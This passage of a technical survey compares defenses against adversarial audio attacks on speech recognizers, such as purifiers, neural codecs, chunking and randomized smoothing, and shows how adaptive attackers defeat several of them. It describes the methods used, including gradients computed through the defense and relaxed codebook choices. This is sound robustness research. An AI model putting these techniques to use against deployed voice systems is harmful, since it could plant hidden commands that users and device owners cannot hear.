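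Converting audio to a mel spectrogram and back protects even recognizers that compute similar features themselves. Hussain and colleagues explain that the rebuilt waveform's features differ slightly from the original's, because the energies and phases are estimates. The protection may therefore come partly from added distortion and not only from discarding the perturbation.

WaveGuard transcribes both the original and the rebuilt audio, and flags the audio if the transcripts differ by more than a threshold. With either the mel or the LPC method, it detected all of Carlini and Wagner's attacks when the attacker didn't know about it. Hussain and colleagues then ran a 5,000-step attack on DeepSpeech that tried to make both transcripts match the target sentence. Computing gradients as if the mel and LPC methods left the audio unchanged didn't work, so they wrote differentiable versions of both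 for the backward pass.

They raised the limit on the perturbation until the detector did no better than guessing. The table gives the average peak of the perturbations at that point, in 16-bit units.

| Processing | Peak of the perturbation | Increase | Exact target from processed audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 81 | | |
| Filtering | 92 | 1 dB | 72% |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 215 | 8 dB | 81% |
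| Lower sampling rate | 342 | 13 dB | 78% |
| LPC | 2,167 | 29 dB | 73% |
| Mel spectrogram | 2,461 | 30 dB | 31% |

Speech at an RMS level of 0.05 has an RMS level of about 1,640 on this scale, so a perturbation that stayed at 2,461 would be louder than the speech. With a limit of 500, which is already easy to hear, the attack never got the exact target sentence from audio rebuilt with either method. The mel detector's AUC was then 0.97. (AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a higher score than a random clean recording, so guessing gives 0.5.)

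These are the best results for any fixed transformation against an adaptive attacker, but they apply to a detector. A purifier would send only the rebuilt audio to the recognizer, so the attacker would no longer have to control the original audio's transcript too and could probably use a quieter perturbation.

Whether the recognizer transcribes the rebuilt audio as the original sentence depends on the attack. In one of Hussain and colleagues' examples, both methods fully restored a sentence after Qin and colleagues' masked attack. Another example used the version of that attack designed to survive playback in a room. After the mel method rebuilt the audio, the recognizer transcribed it as "lady galogolfe and lygam amethurical appointment", which is closer to the attacker's command about a medical appointment than to the original sentence.

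A neural vocoder, a network trained to synthesize speech from a mel spectrogram, produces more natural audio. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Speech Recognition Systems*, Żelasko, Joshi and colleagues (2021) put one before two recognizers, the CTC model DeepSpeech 2 and an attention encoder-decoder built with the Espresso toolkit. They used Qin and colleagues' masked attack on 100 audiobook recordings. The attacker knew about the vocoder only in the last row.

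| System | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER under attack | Target WER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Espresso, undefended | 4.4% | 102.6% | 4.0% |
| Espresso, vocoder | 5.3% | 37.4% | 100.1% |
| Espresso trained with noise, vocoder | 5.2% | 15.8% | 101.7% |
| DeepSpeech 2, undefended | 10.9% | 102.4% | 5.1% |
| DeepSpeech 2, vocoder | 14.1% | 48.0% | 101.8% |
| DeepSpeech 2 trained with noise, no vocoder | 13.2% | 97.2% | 82.6% |
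| DeepSpeech 2 trained with noise, vocoder | 17.0% | 37.2% | 102.4% |
| The same, vocoder and recognizer attacked together | 17.5% | 97.6% | 93.0% |

The vocoder worked well against an attacker who didn't know about it, especially with Espresso. Recognition failed again once the attacker computed gradients through the vocoder, and seven-step PGD was enough to cause much of this failure. At ε = 0.01, WER was 32.1% when the attack ignored the vocoder and 76.7% when it took the vocoder into account.

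Żelasko and colleagues conclude that the vocoder still seems to keep the attacker from getting the chosen sentence, because target WER stayed at 93.0%. The high target WER probably has more to do with their short attack than with the vocoder. The attack took at most 100 steps to reach the sentence and 25 to hide the perturbation, whereas Qin and colleagues had used 1,000 and 4,000. The vocoder accounts for only about ten points, because the noise-trained recognizer had a target WER of 82.6% without it. Noise training alone is unlikely to be such a strong defense, since Pizzi and colleagues' 3,000-step attacks succeeded at least 74% of the time on recognizers trained that way.

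The results on clean audio also weaken the case for using a purifier without retraining the recognizer. The vocoder raised DeepSpeech 2's word error rate on clean audio by about three percentage points, or four when the recognizer had been trained with noise. Further training on vocoder output lowered the noise-trained recognizer's clean error rate from 17.0% to 11.3%.

### Adding noise and removing it again

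A diffusion model learns to turn noise into realistic data by removing a little of it at a time. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model*, use one in a purifier called AudioPure. It first mixes the recording x with random noise z:

$$x_n = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_n}\; x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_n}\; z$$

The factor $\bar\alpha_n$ starts near 1 and shrinks as the number of steps n grows, so more steps add more noise. AudioPure normally uses 3 of the model's 200 steps. The random noise masks the fine pattern of the perturbation. The model then takes the same number of steps in reverse, estimating the noise at each step and subtracting part of it. Because the model was trained on genuine speech, it should remove the perturbation along with the noise.

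Wu and colleagues mention speech recognition as an application, but their main experiments classify recordings of single spoken digits into ten labels, with no transcription. The table gives accuracy under 100-step PGD and under a black-box attack that repeatedly queries the system. The L-infinity limit on the perturbation was 0.002, or an SNR of about 28 dB for speech at an RMS level of 0.05.

| Defense | Clean | L-infinity PGD | L2 PGD | Black-box attack |
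| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 1% | 0% | 21% |
| Low-pass filter | 100% | 1% | 0% | 20% |
| Adversarial training | 100% | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| AudioPure | 97% | 84% | 84% | 86% |

This test was much fairer than the one for the vocoder. The attacker computed full gradients through the diffusion model, accuracy leveled off after about 70 steps, and averaging gradients over more random runs made little difference. AudioPure did better than adversarial training against both PGD attacks but worse against the black-box attack. Adversarial training used ten-step L-infinity attacks, so the model had not been trained against the L2 attack.

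An accuracy of 84% on single digits is still low for longer speech. If errors were independent, the system would transcribe a ten-digit phone number correctly 74% of the time without an attack and 17% of the time with one. WER on full speech is hard to predict from these results because a full recognizer also has to distinguish thousands of words and find where each begins, and its decoder could use context to correct some errors or let one error cause others.

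The amount of noise has to suit the attack, as Wu and colleagues' results with ten-step PGD show:

| Limit on each sample | 1 diffusion step | 3 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.002 | 94% | 89% | 84% | 67% |
| 0.004 | 76% | 86% | 83% | 66% |
| 0.008 | 27% | 85% | 84% | 68% |
| 0.016 | 0% | 53% | 69% | 63% |

Adding too little noise leaves the perturbation intact, but adding too much means the model has to reconstruct speech that the noise has obscured, and it may produce the wrong digit. The defender doesn't need to set a limit on perturbation size for training, but still has to decide how loud an attack to prepare for.

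Results also depend on whether the diffusion model cleans the waveform or the mel spectrogram. The spectrogram version had slightly better accuracy on unattacked audio, 99%, but only 49% under the L2 attack. Both versions add computation to every recording, which Wu and colleagues list as their method's main limitation.

More recent work tries to choose the noise more carefully. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), which deals with identifying speakers, trains a network to predict which noise to add. One version trains on 20-step PGD examples, so it loses the advantage of training without attacks.

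### Neural audio codecs

A neural codec compresses audio into a sequence of entries from learned lists, called codebooks. An encoder turns a short stretch of sound into a vector, and the codec replaces the vector with the nearest entry in the first codebook. Each later codebook encodes the difference that still remains between the vector and the entries chosen so far. A decoder network rebuilds the sound from the sum of the chosen entries. Using more codebooks preserves more of the speech but can also preserve the perturbation.

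Prescott and colleagues placed three codecs in front of Whisper base. The second column of the table gives WER under a PGD attack that ignored the codec, with ε = 0.001. For the last two columns, they treated the compression as the identity on the backward pass and averaged gradients over eight slightly noisy copies. All attacks were untargeted and took 100 steps.

| Compression | Attack ignores codec, ε = 0.001 | Identity gradient, ε = 0.005 | Identity gradient, ε = 0.02 |
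| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MP3 | 19.6% | 59.2% | 107.5% |
| Opus | 19.2% | 21.9% | 55.1% |
| EnCodec | 10.5% | 7.1% | 24.7% |
| DAC | 11.1% | 7.0% | 16.1% |
| Mimi | 8.9% | 7.0% | 23.2% |

Without compression, WER was 38.5% at ε = 0.001. The neural codecs did better than Opus, a codec widely used for internet calls, at about the same bitrate, and better than MP3 at a higher bitrate. They also added few errors on clean speech. WER there was 5.3% without a codec, and with a neural codec it can hardly be above the 7% measured under attack. With wav2vec 2.0, MP3 raised WER under attack from 10.1% to 17.5%.

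The identity-gradient results should arouse suspicion. The identity-gradient attack knew about the codec and could use five times the amplitude, yet it did less damage to all three neural codecs than the attack that ignored the codec. It fails the first of the checks in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*.

This is probably because the identity function is a poor substitute for choosing the nearest entry. For example, if a codebook has two entries, 0 and 1, the codec outputs 0 for an input of 0.4, and the output stays at 0 until the input passes 0.5, when it jumps to 1. The identity gradient is the same everywhere, so it doesn't show where this boundary is.

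Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the choice with a weighted average during the attack. For an input r, entry $e_j$ gets the weight

$$w_j = \frac{\exp\big(-\lVert r-e_j\rVert^2/\tau\big)}{\sum_i \exp\big(-\lVert r-e_i\rVert^2/\tau\big)}$$

At a temperature τ of 1, the input 0.4 gives an output of 0.45. At τ = 0.1, the output is 0.12, much closer to the codec's real output of 0. The output also rises about twice as fast as the input, so the attacker can tell from the gradient that the boundary is near. The attack lowered the temperature gradually, and its results were tested on the real codec.

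This attack made much more progress and generally produced the highest WER of the three. A medium number of codebooks had seemed best when the attack ignored the codec, but that advantage largely disappeared here. Prescott and colleagues didn't tune the temperature for each codec, so an attacker who did could probably raise the WER further. They also didn't try targeted attacks, and it remains unclear whether a codec makes it much harder to make the model transcribe a chosen sentence.

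### Checking whether transcripts agree

Other defenses use the way speech unfolds over time. Yang and colleagues transcribe the first part of a recording by itself and compare the result with the beginning of the full transcript. The two usually agree for ordinary speech, but not when the recording contains a perturbation computed on the whole of it. The check had an AUC of about 0.93 and seemed to resist the adaptive attacks that Yang and colleagues tried.

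Those attacks sometimes failed even with no limit on loudness, which suggested that the attacks themselves were faulty. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* tested a different attack, which made the transcripts of the first quarter, half and three-quarters of a recording match the corresponding parts of the full transcript. It produced the target sentence and fooled the detector every time. The median peak of the perturbation rose only from 41 to 46 in 16-bit units, or 1 dB.

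In *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR*, Shao, Villalba and colleagues (2022) feed the recording to the recognizer in short chunks, so that a perturbation in one part has less influence on words elsewhere. With a recognizer designed for live speech, 0.16-second chunks raised target WER from 19% to 61% under a 500-step attack, but they also raised WER on the same clean recordings from 2.7% to 7.6%. When the attacker used chunks of the same size, target WER fell back to 20%. Varying the chunk size at random would make it harder for the attacker to match, but an attack computed with two-second chunks still had an average target WER of 25% across four chunk sizes.

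Even without an adaptive attacker, detectors can raise too many false alarms. Rajaratnam, Shah and Kalita (2018), in *Isolated and Ensemble Audio Preprocessing Methods for Detecting Adversarial Examples*, combined MP3, speech codecs, filtering and other processing to detect attacks on a model that recognizes single commands. Their best combination caught 91.2% of attacks, and 93.5% of its alarms were correct. Half of the test recordings were attacks, so it must also have flagged about 6% of clean recordings. At that rate, if one command in a thousand were an attack, the detector would raise more than 60 false alarms for every attack, and users would probably turn it off.

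### Whether purification must fail against an adaptive attacker

The repeated failures suggest a general argument against purification:

1. A purifier followed by a recognizer is simply another recognizer, since it takes in audio and outputs text.
2. Recognizers that haven't trained on attacks against themselves are vulnerable to quiet perturbations.
3. An attacker who has the whole system can compute gradients that are good enough to find those perturbations.
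4. An adaptive attacker can therefore defeat the purifier with a quiet perturbation.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The third has held up fairly well, although the attacker may need to write a new approximation for each purifier. Hussain and colleagues had to do this for the mel and LPC methods, and Prescott and colleagues had to do it for the codecs.

The second premise is weaker because it generalizes from recognizers that preserve fine detail in the waveform to systems designed to discard it. If a purifier gave the same output for every perturbed version of a recording within the budget, no attack within that budget could succeed. Human hearing also shows that a system can understand speech without being misled by these perturbations. We can be certain only that an attack will succeed if it is loud enough, since the attacker could drown out the recording with a voice speaking the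 target sentence.

Defenders can therefore argue that a purifier doesn't have to be unbreakable if it forces attackers to add obvious noise. The 30 dB increase for WaveGuard's mel method supports this. An attacker who needs a perturbation louder than the speech can't pass the audio off as an ordinary recording.

However, such figures measure the quietest attack found so far, and a better attack could lower them. WaveGuard's mel method estimates the phase by repeated approximation, and gradients through many such steps may be as misleading as the identity gradient was for the codecs. Forcing the attacker to use a louder perturbation also helps less against attacks played through loudspeakers, where the perturbation is often nearly as loud as the recording that carries it. A purifier that stops the attacker from getting a chosen sentence may still leave the owner with a useless transcript,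 as the vocoder did.

A developer can train the purifier on attacks against the combined purifier and recognizer, as Joshi and colleagues did with their denoiser. This requires computing new attacks throughout training, which purification was supposed to avoid, but the developer can leave the recognizer's weights unchanged.

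## Adding random noise and voting on the transcript

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to a recording, transcribes several noisy copies and combines the results. AudioPure also adds noise but needs a trained model to remove it, while smoothing needs only a recognizer that works well on noisy audio. For classifiers, smoothing provides a mathematical guarantee that no perturbation below a certain size can change the answer, no matter how much computation the attacker uses. Smoothing is harder to use for speech because noisy copies of a sentence rarely produce identical transcripts.

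### The guarantee for a classifier

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any classifier f and build a smoothed classifier g. It returns the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; \mathbb{P}\big[f(x+\varepsilon) = c\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here ε is Gaussian noise, not a bound on the perturbation, and σ is the noise level, the standard deviation of the noise in each sample. Suppose f gives the label A to a share p of the noisy copies, with p above one half. Then g returns A for every perturbed input x + δ that satisfies

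$$\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The inverse normal function Φ⁻¹(p) gives the point, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99.

The proof uses the most fragile classifier that still labels a share p of the noisy copies A. Its boundary is flat and perpendicular to δ, with every other label on the far side. Only the noise in the direction of δ then matters, and it is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. The perturbation shifts all the noisy copies toward the far side, so the share labeled A falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. This share stays above one half as long as δ is within the limit. Any other classifier with the same p labels at least this share A, so the guarantee needs no assumptions about the network.

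Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each image. This took 110 seconds per image on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. At σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier labeled 67% of the photographs correctly. For 49% of all the photographs, the correct label also came with a guarantee against perturbations up to an L2 size of 0.5. Labeling an image without a guarantee took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

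### Why no sentence wins a majority

In their 2021 paper on smoothing, Olivier and Raj report that 100 noisy copies of an utterance typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with their most stable recognizers. A rough calculation shows why. With noise at σ = 0.01, their DeepSpeech 2 recognizer had a WER of 27%. If it got each word right 73% of the time, independently of the others, it would get a 20-word sentence entirely right about once in 540 tries. The 100 transcripts would then usually all be wrong and all different, so a vote among them would end in a tie.

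Most of the words in each transcript are still correct, so voting on words makes more sense. *A Post-Processing System to Yield Reduced Word Error Rates* (Fiscus, 1997) described a method for this called ROVER, which combines the outputs of several different recognizers. Olivier and Raj used it to combine a single recognizer's outputs for several noisy copies of the audio.

Suppose someone says "Please read me the morning news" and three noisy copies give three different transcripts:

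| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy 1 | please | read | me | the | warning | news |
| Copy 2 | please | reed | (none) | the | morning | news |
| Copy 3 | peas | read | me | the | morning | mews |
| Vote | please | read | me | the | morning | news |

ROVER takes the first transcript as a base and aligns the second with it using as few substitutions, insertions and deletions as possible. "Reed" could go under "read" or under "me" with the same number of edits, so ROVER also uses the time at which each word occurs, which a CTC recognizer provides through its frame-by-frame output. ROVER then adds the third transcript in the same way and picks the most frequent entry in each column. The three transcripts have WERs of 17%, 33% and 33%, but the voted transcript has no errors. If two of the transcripts had contained "warning", the vote would have kept that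 mistake.

### Coping with the noise

Voting helps only if the recognizer can transcribe the noisy copies reasonably well. Olivier and Raj tried two ways to improve its accuracy on noisy speech. The first was to fine-tune the recognizer for one epoch on speech with Gaussian noise at the level used in the defense. The second, which requires no retraining, was to apply a speech enhancement filter that estimates how much of the sound is speech and reduces the rest. The table gives WER for DeepSpeech 2 on LibriSpeech's clean test set, with added noise but no attack. Without noise, WER was 9.7%.

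| Method | σ = 0.01 | σ = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Noise only, one copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on whole transcripts, 100 copies | 27% | 69% |
| Average of the network's outputs, 100 copies | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER, 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Enhancement, one copy | 17% | 33% |
| Enhancement and ROVER, 16 copies | 14% | 26% |
| Noise training, one copy | 11% | 16% |
| Noise training and ROVER, 16 copies | 9% | 12% |

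At σ = 0.02, noise training and voting together cut WER from 63% to 12%. Most of the improvement came from training, which alone cut WER to 16%. For the recognizer without noise training, using 32 copies was no better than using 16. Enhancement did not help a recognizer trained on noise, but it is useful to a developer who can't retrain. With a transformer that had not trained on noise, enhancement and voting lowered WER from 35% to 15% at σ = 0.02.

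(One passage of the paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2, ten times those in its tables, with SNRs of 10 to 14 dB and 7 to 11 dB. For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, noise at 0.01 gives an SNR of 14 dB, while noise at 0.1 would be twice as strong as the speech. The tables are therefore almost certainly right.)

### Results under attack

Olivier and Raj attacked the first 100 test recordings with full knowledge of the defense. Random noise makes each gradient unreliable, so they averaged 16 gradients at every step, much as over-the-air attackers average over rooms. They treated the enhancement filter as the identity function on the backward pass. The table gives ground-truth WER, capped at 100%, under 50-step untargeted PGD at four SNRs. The last column gives the SNR that Carlini and Wagner's targeted attack needed.

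| DeepSpeech 2 | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | Targeted attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undefended | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 16 dB |
| Noise training only, σ = 0.01 | 12% | 50% | 64% | 82% | 100% | 19 dB |
| Noise training and one noisy copy, σ = 0.01 | 11% | 30% | 46% | 57% | 82% | 14 dB |
| Noise training and 16 votes, σ = 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 14 dB |
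| Noise training and 16 votes, σ = 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 8 dB |
| Enhancement and 16 votes, σ = 0.02 | 36% | 40% | 46% | 56% | 71% | 5 dB |

The targeted attack still succeeded against every defense. With noise training and voting, target WER was at most 8%, so the recognizer output nearly all of the attacker's words. But the attacker needed a much louder perturbation. The SNR fell from 27 dB to 14 dB for σ = 0.01 (about 4 times the amplitude) and to 8 dB for σ = 0.02 (about 9 times). For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, these perturbations were about as loud as the defender's noise. At σ = 0.02, Olivier and Raj found them clearly audible even after refining them with Qin and colleagues' masking method.

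With smoothing, untargeted attacks needed a perturbation about 10 dB louder to do similar damage. Olivier and Raj say that their defense succeeds against all inaudible attacks, and that noise becomes easy to hear at an SNR of about 20 to 25 dB. By that standard, the claim holds only for targeted attacks. Under untargeted attacks, the best version still got about three words in ten wrong at 35 dB and more than half wrong at 25 dB.

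Voting made almost no difference to these attacks. At σ = 0.02, it lowered WER on unattacked speech from 19% to 14%, but it left WER at 46% under attack at an SNR of 30 dB. This is probably because voting can remove only mistakes that differ between copies, as those caused by random noise do, while the perturbation is the same in every copy and pushes them all toward the same mistakes. The protection therefore comes from the noise and the noise training, and voting mainly corrects the mistakes that the noise causes on unattacked speech.

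Training with noise also helped when no noise was added at test time. Targeted attacks had to be 8 dB louder to succeed, compared with about 3 dB for the two attention models that Pizzi and colleagues trained with background noise and echoes. Olivier and Raj used white noise, which may cover more of the directions an attacker can use, but they trained only one model at each noise level.

The results with enhancement are less certain because an attacker who wrote a differentiable version of the filter, instead of using the identity, might succeed with a perturbation quieter than 5 dB. Averaging gradients raised the noise-trained recognizer's WER from 29% to 34% at an SNR of 35 dB.

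Żelasko and colleagues had earlier tested smoothing with one noisy copy, without voting or averaging gradients. On a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2 with σ = 0.01, their short masked attack had a target WER of 87%. Olivier and Raj's attack on a similar system, which averaged its gradients and had no limit on loudness, had a target WER of 11%.

Whisper seems well suited to smoothing because it already copes with noise. In their later paper on Whisper, Olivier and Raj tried smoothing on the base model without noise training.

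| Noise level | No attack | Attack at 40 dB | Attack at 35 dB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 3.4% | 80.4% | 90.3% |
| σ = 0.02 | 9.6% | 21.4% | 35.6% |
| σ = 0.03 | 18.9% | 27.8% | 37.6% |

Noise at 0.02 removed more than half of the errors under attack but nearly tripled WER on clean speech. More noise made every result worse. Olivier and Raj don't say whether this attack averaged its gradients, so the figures under attack may be too favorable.

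### Shaped noise and random precision

White noise is equally strong at every frequency, so it drowns out the quiet parts of speech before the loud ones. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, made the noise follow the masking threshold instead. Masked attacks hide their perturbations just below that threshold, so noise at that level should disturb the attack with little harm to the speech.

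They tested this on Lingvo against Qin and colleagues' masked attack. With shaped noise, WER on clean speech was 3.1%, compared with 4.9% for rounding samples to multiples of 256 and 6.4% for MP3 compression. Under attack, however, WER against the true transcript was 19.4% with shaped noise, 10.0% with rounding and 14.6% with MP3. All three defenses stopped the attacker from getting the chosen sentence.

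Mendes and Hogan expect their method to resist adaptive attacks better than rounding or MP3 because it is random, but they did not test this. It may resist them less well than they expect, because it increases the strength of each frequency by a random amount whose mean is three times its standard deviation and leaves the phase unchanged. Most of the change is therefore a predictable boost that an attacker could include in the gradient computation.

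Cohen and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply here either, because the noise depends on the recording, which lets the attacker influence the noise. A defender could keep the guarantee by using a fixed noise spectrum that is stronger at frequencies where speech is usually loud. The limit on the perturbation would then also vary with frequency.

*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* (Pizarro, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2026) varies the precision of the recognizer's arithmetic and leaves the audio unchanged. For each recording, the software chooses at random among three number formats, one with 32 bits and two with 16. WER on clean speech hardly changed for most of the models tested. A targeted attack computed for one format often failed in another. For a CTC recognizer trained with 32-bit numbers, random switching lowered the share of attacks that produced exactly the target text from 100% to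 61%. But most of the attacker's words remained, since WER against the target text was only 11%.

An attacker who knows about the switching can optimize for all three formats at once. Pizarro and colleagues did this against CTC recognizers for German and succeeded every time, with perturbations only 1 to 2 dB louder than before. Three formats are few enough to cover at every step, whereas Gaussian noise is different every time. Gaussian noise also changes the sound far more than rounding inside the network does, so it lowers accuracy more and forces the attacker to use louder perturbations.

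### A guarantee for transcripts

Cohen and colleagues' theorem needs a classifier, and Olivier and Raj turn a recognizer into one by asking a yes-or-no question. They fix a sentence s and an error limit k, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy has a WER below k against s. If the answer is yes with probability at least p, and p is above one half, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big[\mathrm{WER}(f(x+\delta+\varepsilon),\, s) < k\big] > \tfrac{1}{2} \quad \text{for every } \lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

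With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.9, the limit is 0.01 × 1.28 = 0.0128. Ten seconds of audio have 160,000 samples, so a perturbation of that size spread evenly over them changes each one by 0.0128/400, or about 0.00003, which is roughly one step in a 16-bit file. For speech at an RMS level of 0.05, the SNR is 64 dB. The attacker could instead put the whole perturbation into a single sample, changing it by 420 steps.

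For the six-word sentence about the morning news, setting k at 20% allows one wrong word. If 90% of noisy copies give transcripts with at most one error, then more than half still will after any perturbation within the limit. The share may fall to barely above 50%, and the one error may be in the word that matters most.

The guarantee covers the transcripts of single noisy copies, not the result of the vote. Suppose 9 of 16 transcripts are within the error limit and the other 7 all contain the attacker's sentence. At any position where 3 of the 9 are wrong, the attacker's word wins by 7 votes to 6. Olivier and Raj mention that center smoothing, a general method for outputs that have a distance measure, might give a tighter bound.

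In practice, the sentence s is the recognizer's own voted transcript, which may differ from what the speaker said, so the guarantee is about stability and not accuracy. It can still be useful when the defender has only the altered recording. If the unaltered original lies within the limit, most of its noisy copies must also give transcripts close to s. So if an attacker gets a chosen sentence with a guarantee attached, either the perturbation was larger than the limit or the original would have produced nearly the same sentence.

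At σ = 0.01, the guarantee in this example ends at an SNR of 64 dB, far above the 14 dB that the targeted attack needed. The true limit for targeted attacks lies between these figures, because the theorem assumes the most fragile classifier possible and the attack may not be the best one.

Adding more noise could not close much of this gap. In ten seconds of audio, the noise has an L2 size of about 400σ. For p = 0.9, the guarantee covers perturbations only up to 1.28σ, which is 50 dB quieter than the noise. To cover the 27 dB perturbation that defeated the undefended recognizer, the defender would need noise at σ = 0.7. That is 14 times the RMS level of the speech, and no recognizer could transcribe the result.

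### The cost of estimating p

To compute a guarantee, the defender first transcribes a small batch of noisy copies and chooses s by vote. The defender then transcribes a fresh batch and counts how many transcripts fall within the error limit. This count gives a statistical lower bound on p, which is $0.001^{1/n}$ at 99.9% confidence if all n transcripts are within the limit. The table shows the largest guarantee this allows for ten seconds of speech at σ = 0.01.

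| Noisy copies | Audio to transcribe | L2 limit | Change per sample, in 16-bit steps | SNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 3 minutes | 0.004 | 0.3 | 74 dB |
| 100 | 17 minutes | 0.015 | 1.2 | 62 dB |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 0.025 | 2.0 | 58 dB |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 0.032 | 2.6 | 56 dB |
| 100,000 | 12 days | 0.038 | 3.1 | 54 dB |

Olivier and Raj wrote that an informative guarantee takes tens of thousands of copies, more than they could run on their graphics card. That is true of the larger limits, but going from 100 copies to 100,000 makes the limit only two and a half times as large. If the true share is 95%, a few hundred copies are enough to show that p is at least 0.9. A fast modern recognizer could probably run that many for important recordings, though not for every command to a voice assistant. A harder problem is that even the last row covers only perturbations far quieter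 than most attackers need theirs to be.

No one seems to have published measured guarantees for a full speech recognizer. The closest recent work is *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, in which Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) certify models that label spoken commands and environmental sounds. They used 10,000 noisy copies per clip, and the median guarantee ended at an SNR between 66 and 91 dB. For both kinds of sound, the median limit was 3.2σ, the most that 10,000 copies can prove, so more copies would have raised it a little.

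Park and colleagues also warn that a guarantee covers only changes to the values that receive the noise. At σ = 0.02, adding noise to the mel features of environmental sounds gave a guarantee for 68% of clips, compared with 66% when they added it to the waveform. The higher figure is for changes to the mel features, so it does not directly measure robustness to changes in the sound itself.

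## Whether the gains survive stronger and different attacks

An attack is a search for a harmful perturbation, and the search may end far from the worst one. The error rate measured under attack is therefore only a lower limit on the damage that some perturbation in the budget S could do:

$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{found}} \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} \mathrm{WER}(x+\delta)$$

A low measured rate supports the claim "this recognizer is robust" only if the two sides are close and real attackers stay inside S. The claim therefore rests on four premises, and each has failed in at least one published test:

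- The attacker knew about the defense. With a vocoder in front of a noise-trained DeepSpeech 2, WER was 37% when the attacker ignored the vocoder and 98% when Żelasko and colleagues computed gradients through it.
- The attack ran long enough. When Joshi and colleagues went from 7 steps to 500, WER on one of their defended systems rose from 12% to 62%.
- The loss suited the model and the attacker's goal. Olivier and Raj found transformers more robust than LSTMs under untargeted PGD and less robust under a targeted attack.
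- The budget covered what attackers do. Joshi and colleagues' fine-tuned recognizer became easier to steer than the undefended one when perturbations reached five times the largest size used in training.

An uninformed attacker, a short attack or a poor loss function makes the measured error rate too low. With a badly chosen perturbation budget, the measured rate may be accurate but may not apply to the perturbations that matter. A recognizer tested with any of these faults may still be robust, but the test gives little reason to think so.

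A weak attack can be hard to recognize without a stronger one for comparison. The live attack by Xie and colleagues uses only the first few seconds of an utterance and a language model's prediction of the next words to compute a perturbation for speech that hasn't been spoken yet. At an SNR of 20 dB, it raised the WER of a wav2vec 2.0 model from 2.1% to 35.6%. With no processing delay, it did more damage than PGD, although PGD used the whole recording and the correct transcript. An attack with that much information should do at least as well as one that relies on predicted words, so PGD must have fallen well short of the worst case. A defense tested only against this PGD attack would have looked more robust than it was.

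### Three defenses under three different tests

The table shows one of the better tests of each kind of defense. In all three tests, the attacker knew about the defense. The SNRs in the first two rows are based on an assumed speech RMS level of 0.05.

| Defense | Budget in the test | Attack | Cost on clean speech | What the attacker achieved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial training, Joshi and colleagues | ±0.01 per sample (14 dB) | targeted, 500 steps | WER 4.5% → 5.0% | 69% WER, but hardly any of the chosen words |
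| Purification with AudioPure, Wu and colleagues | ±0.002 per sample (28 dB) | PGD, 100 steps | digit accuracy 100% → 97% | 16% of digits wrong |
| Smoothing with 16 votes, Olivier and Raj | 25 dB | untargeted, 50 steps | WER 8% → 9% | 59% WER; a targeted attack needed 14 dB |

The table is not a reliable ranking of the three defenses, because the differences between its rows could come from any of several choices in how they were tested. AudioPure appears to be the best, but it was tested only on distinguishing ten digits, under a perturbation with about a twenty-fifth of the energy allowed in the first row. Joshi and colleagues used a targeted attack, and an untargeted one would probably have caused more errors. The smoothing test used an older recognizer and the fewest steps.

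Joshi and colleagues came closest to a common test by testing random noise, a denoiser and adversarial training against the same attacks. But their noise was a tenth as strong as the weakest noise Olivier and Raj used for smoothing, and they did not vote among transcripts of several noisy copies, so the poor result for random noise is weak evidence about how well smoothing works when done properly.

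Nafez and colleagues compared purification and adversarial training on Whisper medium, using perturbations computed on the public Whisper model at an SNR of 27 dB.

| Defense | Clean WER, Polish | WER under attack, Polish | Clean WER, Portuguese | WER under attack, Portuguese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 9.6% | 86.7% | 12.5% | 83.6% |
| The same, with a speech denoiser | 10.9% | 64.2% | 14.2% | 62.5% |
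| The same, with a diffusion purifier | 23.1% | 51.8% | 29.4% | 54.4% |
| Standard adversarial fine-tuning | 12.9% | 44.0% | 16.1% | 42.9% |
| TransferBreaker | 12.0% | 24.2% | 15.1% | 21.7% |

Here adversarial training clearly did better than purification. The purifier more than doubled WER on clean speech and still left more than half the words wrong under attack, even though the attacker did not take it into account. An attack designed to defeat the purifier would presumably have done more damage. But the comparison covers only one purifier with one set of settings, and TransferBreaker had trained on attacks computed on the same public model.

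### Changing the features and resynthesizing the speech

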